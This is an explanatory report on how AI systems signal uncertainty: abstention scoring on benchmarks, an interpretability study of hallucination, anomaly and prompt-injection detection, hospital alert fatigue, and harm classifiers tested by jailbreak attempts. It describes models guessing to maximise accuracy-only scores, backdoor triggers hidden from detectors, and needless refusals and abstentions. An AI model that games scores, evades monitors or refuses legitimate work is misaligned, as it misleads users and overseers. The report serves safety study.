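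Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from mentions in its training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365, so any date it writes will probably be wrong, and it can avoid such errors only by declining to answer.

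Most tests of language models award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could score "I don't know" lower than a helpful answer containing false statements.

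They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating this penalty in the question. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A mistake loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (misprinted as 2 in the 2025 paper and corrected in the 2026 version), and 9 points at 0.9. The threshold follows from the ratio of the losses, as it does for the animal deciding whether to flee.

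A comparison of two OpenAI models shows that the less reliable system can have the higher accuracy. Kalai and colleagues gave both models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning how answers would be scored and then with an instruction to always make a best guess.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
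| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes more than three times as many errors. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is more accurate. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the original answers would score −56 per 100 questions for o4-mini and −5 for GPT-5-mini, so both would have done better by not answering any questions.

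This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Accuracy is a reasonable guide to how much a model knows if nobody tries to maximise it. But developers use test scores to choose their data, designs and training methods, so they end up favouring models that guess. Optimising one proxy, the test score, therefore makes another, the model's expression of uncertainty, less reliable.

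Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring models on accuracy would discourage developers from fixing the problem. In February 2026 they had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice. If the model judged its two answers consistent, the system gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained. The percentages below are calculated from the scores they report.

| Model | Correct without the check | Wrong without the check | Correct with the check | Wrong with the check |
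|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the stated penalty was 1 point, the check raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30 per question. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though they had been told the penalty and could have avoided the loss by abstaining every time.

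### Objections to the incentive explanation

Training or instructions can make a model more or less likely to write "I don't know", because that is also a series of tokens. A single instruction reduced GPT-5-mini's abstentions from 63.2 to 1.5 percent. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and abstaining, so rewards can change the style of what it writes but cannot stop it from inventing things. But the argument by Kalai and colleagues does not depend on a model making choices.

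A more serious gap in the evidence concerns why a model invents a citation. It might have no access to the right one, or its training might have rewarded it for not abstaining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes without separating them experimentally. The paper proposes comparing requests about obscure but real material with requests that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but the honest reply differs. The test with four models doesn't fill this gap either, because it shows that scoring by accuracy would penalise a useful check, but not how many hallucinations exist because developers pursued accuracy.

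Developers also often train models on people's ratings of their responses. Because people tend to prefer responses that agree with them, a model can learn to express confidence in whatever the user believes. Changing how benchmarks score abstention would not fix this problem.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all possible inputs. The proof concerns models that must match the truth on every input, so it doesn't contradict the claim in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. That paper, by Kalai and colleagues, describes a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". The system never hallucinates, but it answers very few questions.

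A stated penalty may also be a poor guide to ordinary use, because users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Someone asking about the weight limit of a lift would want more certainty than someone asking what an acronym stands for, and the model would have to infer this from the question.

### How a familiar name can suppress "I don't know"

Test scores cannot show what happens inside a model when it answers a question that it should decline. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. When the model was given the beginning of a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, without a conversation format, it continued with pickleball. It had no information about Batkin, but the name of a sport was a likely way to complete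 the sentence. When it was asked the same question as a user would ask it, it apologised and said that it could find no definite record of him.

The researchers traced the difference by building an approximate copy of the model from about 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then mapped which features influenced the reply. One group, labelled "can't answer", promotes an apology. The format of a conversation activates this group by default, and features for unfamiliar names activate it further.

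A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates other features, which respond to familiar people and to questions with known answers. These features inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model outputs "Basketball". This model therefore declines by default and answers correctly only if something suppresses that default. Anthropic called this result counter-intuitive.

Familiarity with a name is a proxy signal for knowing the answer, but a model can recognize a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers, it declined to answer. Several of the features for familiar people and known answers were active for Karpathy, though less than for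 Jordan. They seem to have suppressed the model's default of declining, even though it could not correctly name one of his papers.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features in the original model. When they activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. The same change made it invent a paper by Batson, and the effect grew with the size of the change. When they reduced these features in the question about Karpathy, the model eventually declined to answer. Because the researchers changed the features directly, these results are stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be.

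Contrary to expectation, activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their usual levels to change the output, which suggests that the circuit they found is only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to report successes. The Karpathy case shows one way a hallucination can arise in one older model, but not what share of hallucinations arise that way.

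If the account is correct, strengthening the default would prevent some invented answers but also block correct ones about people whose names only weakly activate the familiar-name features. The circuit could do better if suppression of the default depended on whether the model had the particular fact, such as a paper's title, and not just on whether the person's name was familiar.

### Errors that repeat

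Comparing answers works well for the invented birthdays because a model without the right date tends to produce a different one each time. Other errors are more stable. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it wrongly replied 2 or 3 every time. With only two different answers, semantic entropy is at most log 2, or about 0.7, whereas ten different answers would give about 2.3.

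One likely cause is that the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as separate letters, and asking again does not change this. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled out the word and found one D. Using a different method can therefore reveal an error that repeating the question does not.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) emphasises that semantic entropy depends only on the distribution of the model's answers. If a model gives the same answer 25 times out of 25, the entropy is zero whether the answer is true or false. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy probably has the same weakness. A probe trained on whether answers are correct could in principle detect some of these errors, if the activations differ from those for correct answers.

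The consistency check on four models gives a rough idea of how often errors repeat. For GPT-5, the check withheld 30 of every 44 wrong answers and 7 of every 49 correct ones, so an inconsistency was about five times as likely when the first answer was wrong. This makes inconsistency a useful signal, but about a third of the wrong answers from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 passed the check, as did about two-thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had abstained on about a third of the questions before the check. These may have included many on which its answers would have varied, which would leave a larger share of repeated errors among the rest. The judge may also have accepted some pairs of answers that differed.

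Recent models still vary widely in how readily they answer when they lack the correct information. In tests by the company Artificial Analysis, reported by the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 86 percent of the questions it failed to answer correctly. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figure was 36 percent.

### Needless abstention

Counting only false answers would make a model that never answers look perfect. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) illustrates this problem with two hypothetical models. One answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right, while the other answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent of those right. The first gives false answers to only 0.05 percent of all questions, compared with 8 percent for the second, but it correctly answers only about 5 percent, compared with 72 percent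 for the second. Researchers need to report both coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) measures false answers and abstentions together, using questions about people, places and other entities. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave matching descriptions for 38.8 percent of the entities. Llama abstained more often and gave false descriptions for 30 percent, compared with 58.7 percent for Gemma, so its extra abstentions replaced false descriptions rather than correct ones. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, which *KGHaluBench* calls excessive, but the rate alone does not show how many of those questions they could have answered.

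Telling a model to guess gives a better indication. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini answered 61.7 percentage points more of the SimpleQA questions, but the share it answered correctly rose by only 5.8 points. About 9 percent of the additional answers were correct, compared with 43 percent of those it gave without the instruction, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have answered incorrectly.

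Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37 to 46 percent when it was prompted to guess, so it had been withholding correct answers to about 9 percent of all questions. Assuming it then answered every question it had previously declined, about 27 percent of those answers were correct. Declining them all was still better than answering them all if a wrong answer loses as much as a correct one gains. As with Nesse's smoke detector, a sensible threshold can produce many false alarms. A signal that better separated right answers from wrong ones would have let the model give more of the right answers without also giving the wrong ones.

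Needless abstention is clearer when the model has enough information to answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gave several older models a 50-question test and instructed them to abstain when the evidence was inadequate. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini invented no answers but declined 10 percent of the answerable questions. The test is too small to give a reliable rate for models in general.

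These studies mostly sort responses into correct, wrong and abstained, so they show little about needless hedging. A correct answer surrounded by warnings counts as correct, even though the warnings may lead a reader to ignore it. If a model attaches the same warning to every answer, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it doesn't help the reader tell correct answers from wrong ones.

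The right amount of abstention also depends on how much harm a mistake would cause, so developers want users to be able to set how confident a model must be before it answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to train models to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt, which failed because the models behaved much the same whatever the target. It proposes a new training method that teaches a model to adjust when it abstains to fit the target. Lowering the target would reduce needless abstentions but cause more errors, and raising it would do the reverse.

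## Anomaly flags for unfamiliar inputs

A classifier that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence. Its confidence reflects only how well one label fits relative to the other, so it can be high when neither fits. An anomaly detector instead learns what normal data look like, scores each new input by how far it departs from them, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection when the aim is to recognise inputs from a different source than the training data.

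### How a detector measures unfamiliarity

A density model learns how likely each input is, and the detector flags inputs with a low likelihood. For images, this likelihood is a density, meaning probability per unit of volume in the space of possible images.

Other detectors use the activations inside a network that already does some task, such as sorting photographs into classes. They usually measure the Mahalanobis distance from the new input's activations to the centre of the nearest class. This distance takes into account how much each activation normally varies. If one activation normally varies by 1 and another by 10, a difference of 5 from the centre gives a distance of 5 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

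Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside a model. A model might give an ordinary-looking answer for an unintended reason, such as a trigger phrase that someone planted during training. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) explains that the detector only has to flag that an unusual mechanism is active, and researchers can then investigate what it does. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors discriminated well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. An attacker who knows about the detector may also be able to disguise the internal activity.

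### House numbers that scored as likelier than the training images

Until about 2018, many researchers expected density models to be a safe way to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) with Glow, a model that can calculate the density of any image exactly. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and gave it photographs of house numbers. They trained another on pictures of clothing and gave it handwritten digits. The scores below are in bits per dimension, and a lower score means a higher likelihood.

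| Training images | Score for new images of the same kind | Score for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

Each colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a gap of 1.07 bits per number adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, and each bit doubles the likelihood. A detector that flagged low likelihoods would have flagged the house numbers less often than the animals and vehicles.

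Like Glow, two other kinds of density model trained on images of animals and vehicles gave a higher likelihood to images of house numbers. Averaging five separately trained copies of Glow did not correct this. But a copy trained on house numbers did not give animals and vehicles a higher likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced it to simple pixel statistics. The two sets of photographs have similar average pixel values, but the values vary less in the house numbers. The house numbers therefore "sit inside of" the other set, closer to the middle of the range, where the model's density is high. Making images greyer, which moves every pixel towards the middle, raised their likelihood. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per dimension. The mathematical analysis is approximate and covers a simplified version of Glow, but it correctly predicted which sets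 of images would score higher.

### Why the likeliest input can be untypical

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are about 14 billion billion billion sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100. About 8 percent of runs therefore have exactly 60 heads, while a run of 100 heads practically never happens.

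Density behaves similarly for images. In a bell-shaped distribution with 3,072 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, the density is highest at the centre. Yet almost every sample lies about 55 units from the centre (the square root of 3,072), because there is far more space at that distance. If the centre were a plain grey image, that image would have the highest density, but the samples would look nothing like it. This could explain why Glow gave house numbers a high likelihood but never produced any when it generated images.

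Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. Their test compares the average likelihood of a batch of inputs with the average for the training data. When the generative model Glow was trained on images of animals and vehicles, the test flagged 42 percent of batches of two house-number images, all batches of ten, and about 1 percent of familiar batches.

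The test fails if unfamiliar images have ordinary likelihoods. Glow, when trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, assigned almost the same likelihoods to animals and vehicles as to faces, so no threshold could separate them. Larger batches did not solve this, and a system that must decide about one input at a time can't wait for a batch.

Later methods correct for an image's simplicity. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes one that divides the image's likelihood by its likelihood under a second model of general background patterns. Another method estimates how much volume surrounds the image. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) count the independent directions in which an image can change and stay in a region of high density. If there are few, the region has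 so little volume that it contains almost no probability despite its high density. Their detector accepts an image only if both its density and this count are high, and it matched or beat the best earlier detectors that used the same models.

Better density estimates alone would not be enough. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density depends on how the data is described. For example, if the sides of some squares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, every side length has the same density. But if the same squares are described by area, a square of 0.01 square metres has ten times the density of a square of 1 square metre, so a density threshold could now flag the large ones.

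Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that a density model supplies only half of a likelihood ratio. It estimates how probable an input is if it comes from the familiar source, but not if it comes from elsewhere. In one of their tests, making a density model fit the familiar data less well steadily improved its detection of unfamiliar images.

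### Harmless and meaningful changes

In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same, as when a classifier trained on daytime photographs of cats and dogs is given a photograph of a dog at night. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model never learned, such as an aeroplane. A useful detector would usually flag semantic shifts and ignore covariate shifts, at least while the model still classifies the inputs correctly.

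Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so their activations overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.54, barely better than guessing. The photographs contained the information that separates a dog from a cat, but the network had discarded most of it. This resembles a failure of the sensor, since a different threshold could not recover that information.

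Detectors that use the network's uncertainty have a different weakness. A photograph of several familiar objects can have several correct labels, so the network divides its confidence among them and the detector may flag an ordinary image. But Li and colleagues found that many unfamiliar images caused little uncertainty. With a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, these detectors accepted over 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average.

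They found the same problem in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a similar threshold, its uncertainty failed to flag more than 90 percent of the examples from each of two other datasets. One dataset has the same task with different text, so missing those examples might do little harm. The other has a different task, judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

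Training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images improves most of these results, but it can reduce accuracy on harmlessly altered images of familiar objects, by over 10 percent in Li and colleagues' experiment. Adding an "anything else" class has a similar limitation. A network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which looked more like the porcupines it had been trained to recognise.

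Some benchmarks now penalise needless flags. The full-spectrum test in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts altered images of familiar classes as normal, so a detector must accept them and still flag new classes. The paper's new method performed about as well as most rivals on this test, and an older method performed best.

### A perfect novelty detector can be a poor warning

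Even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar input would measure the wrong thing if its purpose were to catch mistakes, because "unusual" is a proxy for "dangerous". In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how good a proxy it is by simulating a perfect detector. They could simulate one because they knew which images came from the original dataset and which they had altered or taken from elsewhere.

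One of their examples is a classifier whose accuracy falls from 93.7 percent on ordinary images to 80.4 percent on images twice as bright. Suppose it receives 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 brightened ones, and a perfect novelty detector flags all the brightened ones and nothing else. The figures below follow from the accuracies they report.

| Brightness | Accuracy on brightened images | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged | Likelihood ratio for an error |
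|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 80.4% | 76% | 46% | 1.6 |
| 3 times | 55.2% | 88% | 37% | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 37.9% | 91% | 29% | 3.2 |

At twice the brightness, every flagged image is unfamiliar, but the classifier labels about four in five of them correctly. The detector also misses the classifier's 63 mistakes on ordinary images. As the images get brighter, the classifier gets more of them wrong, so a flag becomes better evidence of an error. Novelty is therefore useful evidence of error only to the extent that the model performs badly on unfamiliar inputs.

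When the unfamiliar images all belong to new classes, the classifier can't label any of them correctly, so every flag is justified. Even then, the perfect detector missed over 7 percent of the classifier's errors in more than half of the tests, because those errors occurred on familiar images. Guérin and colleagues also found that the detectors best at recognising novelty were not always best at catching errors, so a developer who chose a detector by its novelty score could pick the wrong one.

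They recommend judging a detector by whether it flags the classifier's wrong answers, however familiar the input. By that standard, the detector's examples of normal data should leave out training images that the classifier gets wrong. Their classifier mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images. Removing such images from the detector's examples raised the share of errors it caught from 75 to 77 percent, while the share of flags that were correct barely changed.

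*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies a similar idea to a system that uses camera images for landing aircraft. Its monitor checks whether the network's activations contain the features its estimate normally relies on. If they are absent, the system should discard the estimate, even if the image looks ordinary and the output seems confident. The circuit for familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku lacked such a check.

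### Odd formatting, odd filenames and odd agents

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to define for a language model whose training text covers much of the internet. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by training a small model from scratch on children's stories with practically no typing errors, then giving it text that contains them. The paper also treats unusual language style and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) as unfamiliar inputs. Typing errors are usually harmless, unlike jailbreaks, so a developer could not use an unfamiliarity flag alone to decide which inputs to block.

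*PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to replace the instructions a model is supposed to follow. It separates changes of subject from changes of format. These detectors learn from examples of attacks, so they are not pure novelty detectors, but they must also handle unfamiliar text. On computer code, a detector built on the small language model DistilBERT caught only 43.5 percent of attacks, with few false alarms. On legal text, it caught nearly all attacks but blocked more legitimate requests.

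Reformatting text mainly caused false alarms. For example, harmless text could trigger a detector if it began like an instruction. *PIDS-Bench* qualifies this result because nobody independently checked that the reformatted text kept its meaning, and because the harmless examples already contained language about security.

Language models can make the same mistake when they act as detectors. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), models searched records of computer activity for signs of an attack. Their explanations of real attacks were fairly accurate, but they flagged a lot of harmless activity, apparently because it involved an odd name or happened very often. These signs are unreliable because a disk backup also produces a lot of activity, and an attacker can give a malicious program an ordinary name.

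AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, so an anomaly may be in the sequence of actions rather than in any single input. *TrajAD* (2026) creates abnormal sequences by altering a correct one and letting the agent continue from there. General-purpose models struggled to recognise them, while a specially trained detector did better and could stop the agent before its next step. *OpenClawBench* (2026) uses records of real agent runs. Its detector flagged 18.2 percent of cases, but only 14.8 percent were anomalous, so even if it caught every anomaly, about a fifth of its flags were false. The paper warns that using it to stop agents without human review could block legitimate work.

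### The Epic sepsis model and alert fatigue

Hospitals have more experience with automated alarms than AI developers do. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to over half of US hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. The model monitors patients rather than itself, and it looks for one illness instead of anything unusual, but it shows what can happen when staff have to act on a weak signal.

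Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67 percent), although it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Only 12 percent of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, and an alert was only about 1.9 times as likely in a stay with sepsis as in one without. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, so it seldom alerted staff to cases they were overlooking.

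The Epic sepsis model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Part of the difference came from the choice of target. According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's IHPI, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset by when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do. It also used antibiotic orders as evidence, and such an order often means a doctor already suspects an infection. The Michigan researchers excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened.

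Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. The score needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four systems, so a threshold that worked in one could be badly wrong in another. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

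The new version still raises many false alarms. At the threshold that caught 60 percent of cases, staff would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Results for whole hospital stays look better partly because the model has many chances to raise a correct alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 when each stay is counted once, but only 0.62 when every score is counted. The second figure is closer to what a nurse faces when deciding whether to act on the latest alert.

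Alert fatigue occurs when people receive so many alerts, most of them false, that they respond more slowly or stop responding. It reduces the signal's authority, as when Brand's patients ignored the glove. False alarms can also lead people to miss real cases. Suppose an alarm catches 60 of 100 cases and staff act on 80 percent of its alerts, so 48 patients benefit. A lower threshold catches 80 cases but raises so many more alerts that staff act on only half of them, and 40 patients benefit. The more sensitive alarm does less good, even before counting wasted staff time. The Michigan researchers judged the risk of fatigue from the number and value of the alerts, not from how staff responded, so the size of this effect for the Epic model is unknown.

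Wong, Currey and colleagues say that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false. They suggest adding a check by a bedside nurse, who can examine the patient for signs that the score does not include.

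## Harm classifiers and refusals

A sepsis alert goes to a nurse, who can ignore it. When a language model receives a request that looks harmful, the system usually responds automatically by refusing or passing the request to a less capable model. If the alarm is false, the user usually can't override it.

A refusal can come from a harm classifier or from the main model's own training. A harm classifier is a separate AI system that scores the main model's inputs and outputs and can block either. Developers also train the main model to decline harmful requests, so it learns to write an apology instead of an answer. To do this, it may use an internal representation of harm, which is a pattern in its activations that differs between harmful and harmless requests.

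A classifier produces a score, so its developers can choose the threshold and change it later. Learned refusal has no threshold that developers can set directly. The point at which a model starts refusing depends on its training examples and on how strongly training penalised each kind of mistake, though instructions can still shift it somewhat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions placed before the conversation improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

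### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a set of classifiers Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A "constitution" lists in plain language what the classifiers should block, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and what they should allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers translate and reword these for variety, and add harmless examples from other sources. They then train one classifier to score requests and another to score answers.

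After each token the main model writes, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds by trying many combinations for the two classifiers and choosing the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was that the classifiers could raise the false-alarm rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on a collection of real multi-turn conversations. The rule for an animal fleeing a noise instead weighs the harm of a missed threat against the harm of a false alarm. That rule is hard to apply here because nobody can estimate precisely how much harm a missed request about weapons would do.

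An early prototype was designed mainly to catch attacks, with no strict limit on refusals. In more than 3,000 hours of trying, paid testers found no single approach that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it was of little use to ordinary users.

### What the classifiers catch and what they miss

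The next version covered only chemical weapons and used smaller models as classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 percent. It raised the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. The increase in false positives was larger for questions about chemistry. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7 percent more computation. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same methods to all four kinds of weapon, the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74 percent.

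The classifiers stopped many more harmful prompts than safety training alone. In a sample of prompts from the earlier testing, about 16 percent succeeded against a model with no safety training and about 14 percent against one with it. Adding the request classifier reduced the success rate to 2 percent, and adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5 percent. The testers had written many of these prompts to get past the safeguards, so the comparison understates how often a trained model refuses a plain harmful request.

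For the same reason, 4.4 percent is not the share of harmful requests that the system would miss in ordinary use. The test used artificial attempts to evade the safeguards and get answers to ten chosen questions, and real attempts may be easier or harder to detect.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes three changes. It replaces the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request. It then adds a classifier that uses less compute to screen all traffic, so that the more compute-intensive one examines only suspicious exchanges. Finally, it replaces the screening classifier with a probe on the main model's activations, which the model has to compute anyway. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, where the final score combines the probe's output with the classifier's in nearly equal parts.

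The probe must also score an answer before it is complete. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one later becomes harmful. Standard training gives each whole answer a single label, so it would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight in training to the places where the probe's harm score is highest, so the probe can score the harmless opening as harmless. They also average the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not stop an answer.

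| System | Computing cost relative to the first row | Serious successful attacks per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

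The saving in computing is large. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses about 1 percent of the computing needed to run one of its larger models. The gain in detection is less certain. Testers had 13 serious successes in 695,000 attempts against the first system and one in 198,000 attempts against the final system. If the two systems were equally strong, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time. The test questions and the models behind the classifiers also changed between versions.

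In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, refusals fell by about 30 percent, from 0.073 percent of traffic with their version of the older design to 0.05 percent with the final system. Anthropic describes the fall as 87 percent because it starts from the 0.38 percent reported in the 2025 study. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. These rates count every refusal, including any correct ones, so the false alarm rate may be lower still.

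### When most flags are false

Suppose that 100 of one million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.4 percent of the rest. It produces 95 correct flags and about 4,000 false ones, so only about 2.3 percent of its flags are correct. A harmful request is still about 240 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one, and a flag raises the probability of harm from 0.01 percent to about 2.3 percent.

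| Invented case, one million requests | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 95 | 4,000 | 2.3% |
| 10,000 harmful requests | 9,500 | 3,960 | 71% |
| 100 harmful requests and a second check | 90 | 200 | 31% |

The second row uses the same classifier on traffic where harmful requests are 100 times as common. Anthropic makes some use of such differences between users by considering "trust signals" to reduce false alarms, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The third row adds a second classifier that confirms 95 percent of the correct flags and 5 percent of the false ones, assuming its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If both classifiers react to the same misleading words, the second check removes fewer false flags. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores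 agreed less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with an external classifier worked well.

With 42 false flags for every correct one, flagging does more good than harm if a missed request is more than 42 times as bad as a false flag. That is easy to accept if the missed request could help someone make a nerve agent and the false flag gives a student a slightly weaker answer. It would be much harder to accept if a flag led the company to close the user's account or report them to the police without further checks, because 42 innocent people would suffer for each guilty one. Human reviewers who had to read all 4,095 flagged requests might also stop taking them seriously, as hospital staff can with alarms.

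An average also doesn't show who gets the false flags. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests are harmless biology questions, and they receive 3,500 of the 4,000 false flags. The classifier then blocks 35 percent of harmless biology questions, while most other users never notice it.

### The safety margin around Claude Fable 5

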